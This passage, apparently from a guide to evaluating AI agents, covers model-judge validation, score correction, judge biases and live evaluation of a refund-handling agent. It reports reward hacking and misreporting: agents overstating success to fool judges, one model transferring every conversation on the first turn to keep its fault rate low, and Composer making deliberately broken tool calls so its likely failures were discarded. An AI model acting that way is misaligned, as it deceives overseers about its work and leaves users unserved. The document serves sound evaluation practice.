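| Weights for refund, identity, explanation and courtesy | Old version | New version | Lead of the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 2, 1 | 84.2% | 86.7% | +2.5 points |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 83.8% | 86.3% | +2.5 points |
| 4, 6, 1, 1 | 87.5% | 86.7% | −0.8 points |

The new version scores higher whenever the refund and the explanation together carry more weight than the identity check, so the staff only need to agree on that comparison, not on four exact weights. The new version also skips the identity check in 15% of runs, compared with 5% for the old one. That difference would matter more than the total score if the check were a gate.

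Published sensitivity checks can change a rubric's weights too little to be informative. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) grades answers on seven qualities and gives numerical accuracy and medical safety 1.25 times the weight of the others. One system led another by 0.103 points on a two-point scale with these weights and by 0.109 with equal weights. But equalizing the weights only lowered the two heavier ones from 16.7% to 14.3% each, so a large effect was unlikely. The study also records critical failures separately so that averaging doesn't hide them, whatever the weights.

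Trace2Eval weights accuracy at 50%, code quality at 35% and user experience at 15%. Recalculating the totals from its published group scores with equal weights makes only one change to the order of the nine models tested in Claude Code, moving DeepSeek-V4-Pro past GPT-5.5 into seventh. Claude Fable 5 leads in all three groups, so it would rank first under any group weights.

The top of the ranking is less secure in the other harness, OpenHands. Fable 5 has a published total of 89.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol 87.5, but GPT-5.6 Sol scores higher in both code quality and user experience. Applying the official weights to the published group averages puts GPT-5.6 Sol ahead by 0.1. The discrepancy probably arises because Trace2Eval leaves out dimensions that don't apply to a task and redistributes their weight before averaging. If so, the order of the top two depends on how the benchmark handles inapplicable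 criteria, even with the expert weights unchanged.

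## Model judges: when their scores can be trusted

The verdicts on a rubric's criteria can be wrong, and changing the weights doesn't correct them. On a large suite, the verdicts usually come from a model judge, because people can't read thousands of traces a week. The judge will pass some bad runs and fail some good ones, and the shop can't interpret the judge's scores without knowing how often it makes each mistake.

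### Running a judge on a trace

A judge's prompt contains the task, the criteria, the trace and instructions for answering. *AJ-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark of judges, includes an example prompt that instructs the model to look for errors in the run, explain why the run succeeded or failed, and then give a verdict in a fixed format. The order matters because the model's reasoning can influence the verdict only if the model writes it first.

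The trace alone doesn't prove the outcome, so *MM-ToolSandBox* gives its judge a list of database changes and the completion criteria. The refund judge likewise needs the refund record and the policy in force that day.

The shop can ask about all the criteria in one call or make a separate call for each. A single call is cheaper, but a strong impression left by one thing, such as a rude reply, may affect the verdicts on other criteria. Anthropic suggests using a separate judge for each dimension and letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks evidence, so that it doesn't make any up. A judge's output for an invented refund run could look like this:

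| Criterion | Verdict | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|
| Verified the customer before any refund | Met | Step 2, `verify_identity` returned a match |
| Explained why the policy allows the refund | Not met | Step 6 gives no reason |
| Promised no date that a tool had not returned | Unknown | The result of step 4 is cut off in the log |

With output in this form, a script can check that the cited steps exist and that any quotations appear in the trace, and send "Unknown" answers to a person. It also has to handle malformed answers. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback on students' programs, and 9.7% of the judgements had no usable label because fields were missing or didn't match.

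When a trace is long, evaluators have to choose what to show the judge. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that operate phone apps. A judge given 48 screenshots spread across the run was 2 to 7 points more accurate than one given only the last screen. But for the same total number of pixels, 192 tiny screenshots gave worse results than 48 larger ones.

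Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a more selective judge, the Universal Verifier. It writes the rubric from the task alone, because a model that writes and scores a rubric in one call tends to tailor the criteria to what the agent did. It then rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and examines only the most relevant ones for that criterion. For a refund trace, the equivalent would be to judge the identity criterion using only the steps before the payment.

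### Measuring a judge against people

To validate the judge, the shop needs runs that people have labelled. Suppose support staff label 300 runs as good or bad without seeing the judge's verdicts. The shop uses 100 of them to improve the judge's prompt and keeps the other 200 for a final test, because a prompt tuned and tested on the same runs would look better than it is.

Here are invented results for the 200 test runs.

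| | Staff say good | Staff say bad |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 176 | 14 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 6 |

The judge agrees with the staff on 182 runs, or 91%, but a judge that passed every run would agree on 90%, because 180 of the runs are good. Measuring good and bad runs separately is more informative. The judge passes 98% of the good runs (its sensitivity) but rejects only 30% of the bad ones (its specificity).

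Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The staff pass 90% of runs and the judge passes 95%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass a run 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the time and both would fail it 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of the time, so they would agree on 86% of runs by chance. They actually agree on 91%, which gives a kappa of (0.91 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86), or 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

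Jain and colleagues found that most of their 14 model judges passed over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with exactly those rates would agree with the human experts 91% of the time, while a judge that approved everything would agree 92.5% of the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and they were checking comments on code rather than agent runs.

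Kappa also depends on the share of runs that are good. A judge that correctly labels 95% of good runs and 95% of bad ones has a kappa of 0.90 if half the runs are good, but only 0.63 if 95% are good. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing judges by the average of sensitivity and specificity, which doesn't depend on that share. The shop's judge scores 64% on this measure.

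The shop's sample contains only 20 bad runs, so the 30% is a rough estimate, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%. Staff should look for more bad runs to label, for example among customer complaints and failed database checks. If they look only at runs the judge rejected, they will leave out the bad runs it missed.

### How well judges do on agent runs

Some recent studies report very high agreement. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark of phone agents that follow a user's preferences, compared its judge with human labels on 100 runs. Kappa was 0.89 for single criteria and 0.94 for whole tasks. But only one person labelled each run, so we don't know how well two people would have agreed. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92 for a judge that received notes on what each task required and decided by majority vote over several gradings. It counted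 ambiguous cases as agreement, which raises the figure.

Wang and colleagues ran a larger test and got lower results. Nine graduate students labelled 931 phone-agent runs from six benchmarks, with two to four people per run. The team then tested six judging methods with five models each. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. Since 53% of the runs succeeded, a judge that passed every run would have been 53% accurate. The choice of judge could move an agent by as many as 13 places in a ranking.

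Among the runs that nearly every method misjudged, judges based on GPT-5-mini mostly rejected successes, often because they relied on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had finished earlier. Judges based on Qwen2.5-VL-72B mostly accepted failures, such as runs in which the agent did only part of the task or ignored a condition like "nearest".

Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with two older judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge. The table gives the results for 106 web tasks labelled by outside annotators.

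| Judge and its model | Good runs passed | Bad runs rejected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 88% | 40% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 82% | 72% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 88% | 60% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 71% | 74% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 69% | 92% | 0.58 |

The Universal Verifier rarely passes a failed run, but it rejects almost a third of successful ones. On the 140 runs its designers used during development, it had a kappa of 0.64 and passed only 1% of failed runs, compared with 8% here. The tasks and annotators also differed, so overfitting may explain only part of the drop in performance.

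Rosset and colleagues conclude that a judge's design matters more than its model, but Wang and colleagues found almost the reverse. In their tests, a simple judge that read sampled screenshots in order matched or beat most elaborate methods, and among the competitive methods, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of method. One reason to discount Rosset and colleagues' result somewhat is that the outside annotators used the Universal Verifier's own rubric, although they didn't see its scores. Sharing a rubric with the annotators gives the Verifier an advantage over judges built to other criteria. The shop should therefore try a simple judge with a strong model first and switch to a more complex one only if it does better on the shop's own labelled runs.

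A good judge can also be poorly integrated into a quality check, so that the problems it notices are not flagged. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a deployed agent that their company had built to take food and drink orders. In 100 simulated conversations, the automatic quality check flagged nothing, while human review confirmed 23 defects. Yet the judge had noticed many problems of this kind. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of those notes concerned the shopping cart or the customer's final confirmation.

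But the rubric covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so the judge recorded 113 of those 114 problems under brand voice. The check that could block a release didn't use the rubric scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule. The shop can test for this kind of fault by feeding a run with a known error through the whole system and checking whether it triggers an alarm.

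### Correcting the reported score

If the shop knows how often its judge errs, it can correct the overall score without knowing which verdicts are wrong. Suppose 60% of the refund agent's runs are truly good. The judge passes 95% of good runs and rejects 70% of bad ones, so it also passes 30% of the bad ones. It then reports

0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.57 + 0.12 = 0.69

The score of 69% is nine points too high. Solving the same equation for the true rate gives

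true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the shop's figures, this is (0.69 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.39 / 0.65, or 60%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

This judge overstates the true rate when it is below about 86% and understates it above that, because when most runs are good, the judge has few bad runs to pass by mistake and many good ones to reject by mistake. If 95% of runs were good, it would report 92%. The judge also shrinks differences between scores. A true improvement of ten points appears as only 6.5, because the true difference is multiplied by the denominator, 0.65.

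The corrected score is less precise than the raw one. Suppose the judge has graded one run at each of 1,000 tasks, and staff have labelled 50 good and 50 bad runs to measure its error rates. The raw 69% has a margin of error of about 3 points, while the corrected 60% has one of about 11, by the variance formula in Lee and colleagues' paper. Grading an unlimited number of further runs would only reduce this to about 10, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 human labels. With 200 labels of each kind and the same 1,000 graded runs, the margin would fall to between 6 and 7 points.

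The formula fails for a judge that passes everything, because its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0, which makes the denominator zero. The ordering agent's quality check reported no defects, so no correction could have recovered the 23 that existed. A judge that passes 30% of bad runs should never report an overall pass rate much below 30%. If it reports 20%, the formula gives an impossible result, which means the error rates don't fit the runs it is grading.

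### Comparing versions when the judge's errors change

The correction assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates on every run it grades. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the formula to estimate how often scientific reviews made similar points, lists this assumption among its limitations. The assumption is most doubtful when the shop compares two versions of an agent.

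Suppose 60% of runs are good in both the old and new versions, but the new version writes more convincing closing messages. As a result, the judge rejects only 50% of the new version's bad runs, compared with 70% of the old version's. The invented figures below show both scores corrected with the judge's error rates on the old version.

| | Truly good | Judge reports | After correction with the old error rates |
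|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 60% | 69% | 60% |
| New version | 60% | 77% | 72% |

The raw scores show a false improvement of 8 points. The correction divides this difference by 0.65, which enlarges it to 12 points. The divisor is smaller for a less accurate judge, so the correction enlarges a false improvement even more.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which correcting a judge's scores made them less accurate. The study compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones but did better with Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval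 from 19 to 49.

Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer but made the interval too wide to be useful. Another method, PPI++, did better. It starts with an estimate from the human labels for each model and adjusts it slightly using the judge's verdicts. In the shop example, suppose staff pass 62 of 100 labelled runs by the new version, while the judge passes 70 of those runs and 69% of all runs. The judge's verdicts suggest that the labelled sample is about a point better than average, so the estimate moves from 62% towards 61%. When the judge is poor, the method gives this adjustment little weight. On the biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, though by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

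Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before reusing any of them. Anthropic, by contrast, considers occasional human review sufficient once the grading system is robust. That may be enough while the agent changes little, but the shop needs fresh labels after a change of model or writing style.

### Noise and systematic bias

Some of a judge's errors are random, so it may pass a run on one reading and fail it on the next. Ding had judges grade the same agent traces three times and measured their consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. GPT-4 without a rubric scored 0.68, and Ding's AdaRubric scored 0.84. If a judge errs at random on 10% of readings, a majority vote over three independent readings is wrong 2.8% of the time.

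Voting doesn't help when judges make the same errors. Jain and colleagues let all 14 of their judges vote, and the majority still rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Letting any four judges veto an item raised this to 30.9%. Choosing how many votes to require also takes human labels. On the phone-agent runs, accepting a run when three of six methods passed it found 93% of the successes, and 90% of the accepted runs were real successes. When five votes were required, 95% of the accepted runs were real successes, but only 67% of the successes were found.

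By 2024, research on chat answers had found several systematic biases in model judges, including preferences for longer answers, for answers in a particular position and for their own writing. Judges still favour their own writing when they score with rubrics. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested judges on criteria that a program could check, so the correct verdicts were known. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it wrongly if the answer was their own. On HealthBench, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

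Hiding the author's name from a model judge does little to reduce its bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that hiding the name removed only about 8% of it. The judge may favour the kind of answer it would write.

This bias may be weaker for agent runs. Wang and colleagues found no systematic leniency in two judges that shared a model family with one of the agents. The Qwen judge was stricter with its own family, wrongly passing failed runs 8.8 points less often. The judges may have avoided the bias because they graded mostly screenshots, which show the app rather than the agent's prose. The shop's judge also grades explanations and tone, where style matters more. When comparing two models, the shop should use a judge from a third family, or at least check whether a second judge gives the same ranking.

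Much less is known about judges' preference for length in agent runs than in chat answers. The shop can test its own judge by adding polite filler to the closing messages of some labelled runs. The filler doesn't change the facts, so any change in the verdict beyond the usual noise is a bias. The judge may also overlook the one step that matters in a long trace, which the shop can check by comparing the judge's error rates on short and long runs.

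An agent's description of its own work can also mislead a judge. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that judges pass more failed runs when the agent's account overstates its success, even when the actions are the same. This is a serious weakness because agents often claim success after failing, as the τ2-bench runs showed. The best protection is to give the judge the refund record and have code check it where possible. The Universal Verifier scores the rubric both with and without the screenshots to expose claims the screenshots don't support. It also gives the screenshots priority over the agent's account.

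The judge may not need the agent's reasoning. The most accurate judge in Wang and colleagues' study worked without it. In a separate test, adding the reasoning improved one model by about 1.6 points and did not improve the other.

### When the experts disagree

All these statistics are calculated as if the human labels were correct, but people make mistakes and disagree. The annotators of the phone-agent runs agreed on 88% of labels before discussing their differences. Two people who independently checked 80 conversations with the ordering agent agreed on 90% of them, with a kappa of 0.61. One found 15 defects and the other nine. In seven of the eight conversations where they disagreed, one of them had missed a real defect.

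A judge's kappa should be compared with the kappa between human annotators. The Universal Verifier's 0.58 is slightly above the 0.53 to 0.57 that pairs of human annotators scored on the same runs, though it would look mediocre without that comparison. If the shop's staff agree with each other no more often than with the judge, a better prompt probably won't raise agreement much, and the shop should clarify its policy first.

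Judges and people also have to be compared on the same basis. Researchers often compare the judge with a panel's median rating but compare the panel's members with one another, which favours the judge because a median is less erratic than one person's rating. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each person with the median of the others, reanalysing ratings of code summaries, commit messages (programmers' notes on a change) and code readability. Overall, the best judge from each original study scored below this human baseline. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on those older judges.

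On some of the items that human raters disagreed about most, the model judges seemed to do better than people. He et al. traced much of this advantage to how such items are selected. They are chosen because these particular raters disagreed about them, so the raters' agreement on them is bound to look poor. When the researchers replaced the judge with a human rater who had played no part in the selection, that person seemed to have a similar advantage on the code summaries.

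Human annotators can also change their verdicts after seeing a judge's reasoning. Rosset and colleagues had annotators label runs without seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict, then showed them its reasoning. The annotators reversed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure after finding something in the reasoning that they had missed. Their agreement with the verifier rose from a kappa of 0.39 to 0.63. Some of these reversals were probably corrections, but in others the annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation, so the higher figure isn't independent evidence that the judge is accurate.

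The validation of *MM-ToolSandBox* avoided this problem. Three experts labelled 100 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts, using exactly the information the judge had. This tests whether the judge interprets the evidence as experts do, but not whether the evidence was sufficient, so the shop should also let staff check some cases in the full payment records.

Experts may even change their criteria as they grade. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover some of them only by grading. For example, a support manager may not think about partial refunds until the fortieth conversation, and then want to change the verdict on the twelfth.

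Teams can also use different standards. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 web-agent runs that another benchmark's annotators had marked as successes, and judged eight of them failures under their own guidelines. For example, whether an agent may book a table through OpenTable when the user asked for Resy depends on how strictly one reads the request.

The shop's criteria will probably change while staff label the first 100 runs, and the shop should let them. It should then settle on final wording and relabel the earlier runs before labeling the test runs. If the criteria change again later, the old error rates no longer apply, because they were measured against the old criteria.

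### Optimising an agent against its judge

Developers use a judge's scores to improve an agent as well as to measure it. They may rewrite the agent's instructions until the score rises, or train the model with the judge's verdicts as rewards. Either way, the score can rise because the agent does better work or because its bad work is more likely to pass. In the example of the two versions, the score rose from 69% to 77% although the agent had not improved. A developer who tries 50 sets of instructions and keeps the highest-scoring one may unintentionally select for convincing messages.

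A good judge's rankings can still be useful for training agents. Ding trained a small model on pairs of traces ranked by AdaRubric, and the model's success rate on WebArena rose from 12.3% to 27.8%. It reached only 21.0% when trained on pairs ranked by an older judge. These success rates come from the benchmark itself, so the model had not merely learned to get high scores from the judge.

Wang and colleagues trained a phone agent with four different sources of reward and found that the more accurate ones produced better agents.

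| Source of reward | Correct verdicts | Easy tasks solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that check the phone's state | 94.6% | 54.6% |
| Judge based on GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% |
| Judge based on GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% |
| Judge based on Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% |

The rules had an advantage because the same kind of check measured the final results. The last two judges were equally accurate, but the Qwen judge marked more failed runs as successful, which rewards the agent for failing. That may explain why training with the Qwen judge produced the weaker agent. But the two agents tied on the full set of tasks when the researchers compared them at the end of training instead of at their best point.

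A judge accurate enough to measure an agent may become less accurate once the agent is trained on its verdicts, because training reinforces whatever the judge wrongly accepts. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on rubrics, and its scores rose while its answers became less accurate. After each round, the shop should therefore have staff label new runs on its held-out tasks without seeing the judge's scores. If the judge's score rises from 69% to 77% while the staff's stays at 60%, the shop should stop optimising and read the runs that only the judge passed.

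## Online evals: scoring live runs and comparing versions on real users

Online evals measure how the shop's agent performs after release. Customers now write the requests, including complaints that no test writer imagined, and nobody has worked out the right answers beforehand. The payment service also behaves like a real bank. People use the term "online evaluation" for three activities, but only two of them are evals.

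| Activity | In the refund example | What the shop learns |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Software stores every trace, with times and costs | What the agent did |
| Scoring live runs | Graders check a sample of yesterday's conversations against the payment records | How often the agent did it well |
| Experimenting on live traffic | Half the customers get the new version | Whether the new version does better than the old one |

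Logging is not an eval because it doesn't grade the runs. A dashboard may show 4,000 refunds averaging 50 seconds each, but not whether they were right.

A guardrail checks an action before it happens and can block it, as `process_refund` does when it rejects a request for $101. A grader scores the run afterwards, too late to help that customer. The shop can use the same rule for both. If a guardrail blocks every refund that lacks an identity check, no completed refund will break the rule, so the grader should count the blocked attempts instead. A rise in that number means the agent is getting worse, even though the shop has lost no money.

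### Grading without a reference answer

Live runs have no expected refund to compare against, so graders check whether the parts of a run agree with each other and with the shop's records. Code can compare the agent's closing message with the refund record, and the refund with the price of the item. A model judge can read the policy and decide whether it allowed the refund.

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes live grading of this kind at Keeta, the food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan. Keeta's support agent handles refunds, compensation and cancellations in seven regions. The graders see the conversation, the tool results, the state of the order and the policy in force at the time. They don't see which model produced the conversation or any earlier quality label, because they might base the verdict on those instead of the evidence. A leading outside model analyses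 the case in one call, and an independent reviewer then challenges the analysis. If the evidence is insufficient, the case is marked "inconclusive" instead of pass or fail.

Checks like these are better at showing that a run was wrong than that it was right. If a customer falsely claims that their headphones are broken, the refund will match the message and the policy, even though the shop has refunded a working pair. For a small sample of runs, staff can decide each case without seeing what the agent did, then compare the two decisions. This gives the shop a reference answer, but it takes as much work as handling the request by hand.

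### How many runs to score, and which ones

Suppose the shop scores 500 live runs, chosen at random, and 90% pass. The standard error is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 500) = 0.013

or 1.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to 93%. The formula is simpler than the one for an offline suite because each live request is a new task with a single run, so a random sample already reflects both kinds of variation. Errors by the judge come on top.

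Random sampling finds faults slowly, since 450 of those 500 traces contain none. The shop can instead score more of the runs that look risky, such as those with a refund above $75, a tool error or a customer who has written before. Here is an invented week with 10,000 runs.

| Group | Live runs | Scored | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 500 | 250 | 100 | 40% |
| All others | 9,500 | 250 | 10 | 4% |

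In the scored sample, 110 of 500 runs failed, or 22%. That figure is far too high for the agent as a whole, because half of the sample comes from a group that makes up 5% of the traffic. To correct it, the shop weights each group by its real share:

0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 4% = 5.8%

The standard error of this estimate is 1.2 points, compared with 1.0 for a random sample of the same size. A random sample would have contained about 29 failures, so the shop gets almost four times as many faulty traces to learn from in exchange for slightly less precision. The correction works only if every run has a known chance of selection, so a shop that scores just the risky runs can't estimate how often the other 95% fail.

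Keeta's system also spreads its reviews across different kinds of cases. A screening model gives each conversation a suspicion score, and reviewers get a mixture of the most suspicious cases, cases near the threshold, and cases that scored low or belong to rare types. Jiang and colleagues warn that reviewing only the most suspicious cases would entrench the screener's biases. However, they don't reweight the result. They calculate the failure rate by dividing confirmed failures by all conversations, including those nobody reviewed, so they treat it as a lower bound. The rate would also rise if the company hired more reviewers, even if the agent didn't change.

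Sampling can easily miss rare, severe failures. If one run in that week's 10,000 sends money to the wrong account, a random sample of 500 has a 5% chance of including it. If the sample contains no such failure, the shop can only rule out rates above about 0.6%, or 60 runs a week. Code checks take little compute, so the shop should run them on every run, for example to compare each refund's recipient with the customer whose identity the agent verified. It should use model judges and human reviewers only on the sample. Code checks catch only the failures that somebody foresaw. For the rest, Anthropic recommends reading a sample of transcripts every week and sorting user complaints as they come in.

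### LiteTrajEval, a judge cheap enough for every run

If a model judge is cheap enough, it can grade every live run instead of a sample. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues at Huawei, 2026) describes LiteTrajEval, which grades a whole trace with one model call. It works in four steps.

1. Once for each kind of agent, a model reads typical tool outputs and writes rules for recognising warnings and errors.
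2. For each new trace, ordinary code applies those rules and marks the suspicious steps.
3. The code then shortens the trace to 50,000 characters. It compresses structured data, replaces repeated text with a reference to the earlier copy, and trims the longest outputs, starting with steps that have no warning or error.
4. A model judge scores the shortened trace against a rubric and lists the steps where it thinks the run went wrong, with a cause and a category for the failure.

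Phan and colleagues tested the system on 73 failed runs in which people had marked the failures. Of these, 44 were in the style of Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of agents, and 29 were retail tasks in the style of τ-bench. They compared the system with AgentRx, which calls a model several times per trace, and used GPT-5-mini for both.

| | AgentRx | LiteTrajEval |
|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One, failed runs flagged | 98% | 98% |
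| Magentic-One, failures located to within three steps | 45% | 83% |
| Retail, failed runs flagged | 86% | 90% |
| Retail, failures located to within three steps | 59% | 82% |
| Cost of all 73 runs | $2.46 | $0.42 |
| Time for all 73 runs | 4.4 hours | 31 minutes |

The location rows count only failures in runs the system had flagged. Using DeepSeek-v4-flash as the judge cut the cost to $0.11, and LiteTrajEval still located 73% and 78% of the failures. For traces of similar length, grading 10,000 runs a day would cost about $57 with GPT-5-mini or $15 with DeepSeek.

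The model call is needed because the rules alone flagged only 57% of the Magentic-One failures and 31% of the retail ones. In one retail run, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose but keep the rest of the order. The shop's system could only cancel whole orders, so the agent cancelled everything, and no tool returned an error.

The gap in location accuracy is probably smaller than it looks. The measure doesn't penalise extra guesses, and in the garden-hose run LiteTrajEval named three steps while AgentRx named one. Phan and colleagues also ran AgentRx in its cheapest configuration.

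The test also has a more serious gap for live use: it gives no false-alarm rate, because all 73 runs had failed. A program that picked a random step in every trace would have flagged all of them. Suppose 5% of the shop's 10,000 runs fail, and a judge flags 90% of the failures but also 20% of the good runs. Staff would get 450 real failures mixed with 1,900 false alarms.

Huawei uses LiteTrajEval on an internal agent that investigates faults in its cloud services. The agent makes hundreds of runs a day, each several dozen steps long, and LiteTrajEval can grade all of them with small models that Huawei hosts. The steps it identified seemed plausible to engineers, but nobody has labelled the live runs, so its accuracy on them is unknown.

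### Private data in the traces

A support trace contains names, addresses, order histories and whatever else a customer types. Storing and grading traces exposes that data to more people and models than the original request required.

Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank with more than 100 million customers, runs several support agents. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank protects customer data. Software masks direct identifiers and sensitive financial fields before a conversation enters an evaluation dataset. Staff get access for a limited time according to their role, and the bank audits that access. Its contracts forbid outside model providers to train on the data.

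Masking can also remove evidence a grader needs. If the software replaces every e-mail address with the same placeholder, the grader can't tell whether the agent verified the right customer. The shop can run that check in code before masking and store only the result, or give each customer a consistent false name.

### What customers do afterwards

Customers' behaviour is evidence that no offline eval can supply, but each signal has other possible explanations.

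| Signal | What it may mean | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| A low rating | The agent handled the case badly | The parcel was late, or the policy is strict |
| The customer writes again within a week | The problem remains | The customer has a new problem |
| The customer asks for a person | The agent could not help | The case needed a person from the start |
| Staff reverse the refund | The agent made the wrong decision | Staff apply the policy differently |
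| The bank reverses the payment weeks later | The agent missed a valid claim | The customer is committing fraud |

Few customers give ratings, and those who do are not typical. Suppose 90% of customers are satisfied, but 10% of the satisfied customers leave a rating, compared with 30% of the dissatisfied. Then 75% of the ratings will be positive. The shop can still use ratings to compare two versions of the agent if customers' rating habits are the same for both.

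Satisfaction is also a poor measure of correctness. A customer will be happy with a refund that the policy forbids and may give one star to a correct refusal. Gupta and colleagues note that a company can raise its agent's satisfaction score by transferring hard cases and frustrated customers to human staff, so that the agent handles only the easy ones. They therefore report satisfaction together with the self-service rate, the share of requests resolved without a person.

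Error rates have the same weakness. In one of Keeta's training experiments, the model learned to transfer conversations to a person on the first turn. It completed only 15% of the cases in simulated tests, but reviewers confirmed faults in just 1.88% of its conversations, a lower rate than for any version the company released, because it made hardly any decisions that could be wrong.

Coding tools have had similar trouble. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally tuned Copilot's code suggestions for the share that users accept, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. The makers of the coding tool Cursor trained their model, Composer, on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it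 couldn't get a bad score for code it hadn't written. It also learned to make deliberately broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training software discarded examples with broken calls.

Some outcomes take weeks to appear, which can make a new version look better than it is. Say 2% of refund decisions eventually lead to a dispute, and half of those disputes arrive within two weeks. A version released two weeks ago will show no more than 1%, while last year's version shows 2%. The shop has to compare decisions of the same age, for example by counting only disputes that arrived within 14 days of each decision.

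### Detecting drift

Live results can change even if the shop has released nothing new. This is called drift, and it may come from the agent, its tools, the customers or the grader.

An agent's pass rate can fall because customers' requests have changed, even if the agent hasn't gotten worse. In the offline example, the old version passed 95% of ordinary requests, 55% of awkward ones and 93% of the live mix. If awkward requests rise from 5% to 15% of the mix after a holiday sale, its overall pass rate drops to 89%, although it handles each kind as well as before. Here too, measuring the pass rate separately for each group shows the cause.

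To narrow down other causes, the shop can rerun its offline suite. If the suite's score has fallen too, the model or harness has probably changed. If the score hasn't fallen, the shop should look at the live tools and the new requests. It should also have the judge regrade a fixed set of old traces every month, since different verdicts on the same traces mean the judge has changed. The repair may be small. When a code-completion model's results worsen, GitHub investigates and sometimes only needs to adjust a prompt.

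Small declines are hard to distinguish from noise. With 500 scored runs a week and a 90% pass rate, the difference between two weeks has a standard error of 1.9 points, so a drop of three points may be chance. Tracking many measures makes false alarms more likely. If the shop tests 20 independent measures every week and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, it will have at least one false alarm in 64% of weeks.

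However, a simple count can make drift obvious. Cursor's engineers discovered Composer's habit of asking questions after they saw that the share of its responses with edits was falling.

### A/B tests

In an A/B test, the shop randomly assigns customers to the old or the new version and runs both at the same time, so a holiday sale or a late courier affects both groups alike. Keeta compares versions only this way because its traffic, harness and policies change from month to month.

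Versions should be randomly assigned by customer, not by conversation, so that someone who returns to ask about the same refund gets the same version. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a support system tested this way. Before the test, its developers also checked that the two groups had similar traffic and transfer rates. The same pool of staff handled transfers from both groups.

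The number of runs needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates. The constants are those of the earlier power analysis, for 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm. For a rise from 90% to 92%, this is

7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.0736) / 0.0004 ≈ 3,200

The shop would need 3,200 scored runs per version, or 6,400 in all. To detect a one-point rise, it would need about 13,500 per version. An imperfect judge also raises the number. With the judge in the earlier example, which passes 95% of good runs and 30% of bad ones, the two-point rise would show up as 1.3 points, so the shop would need about 9,000 runs per version. If the shop relies on ratings and 5% of customers leave one, it would need 64,000 conversations to collect 3,200 ratings.

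These numbers limit how many ideas a company can test. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) reports that each experiment on a tool-using assistant at Meta takes seven days and covers only a handful of the versions that teams would like to compare.

### Gradual release

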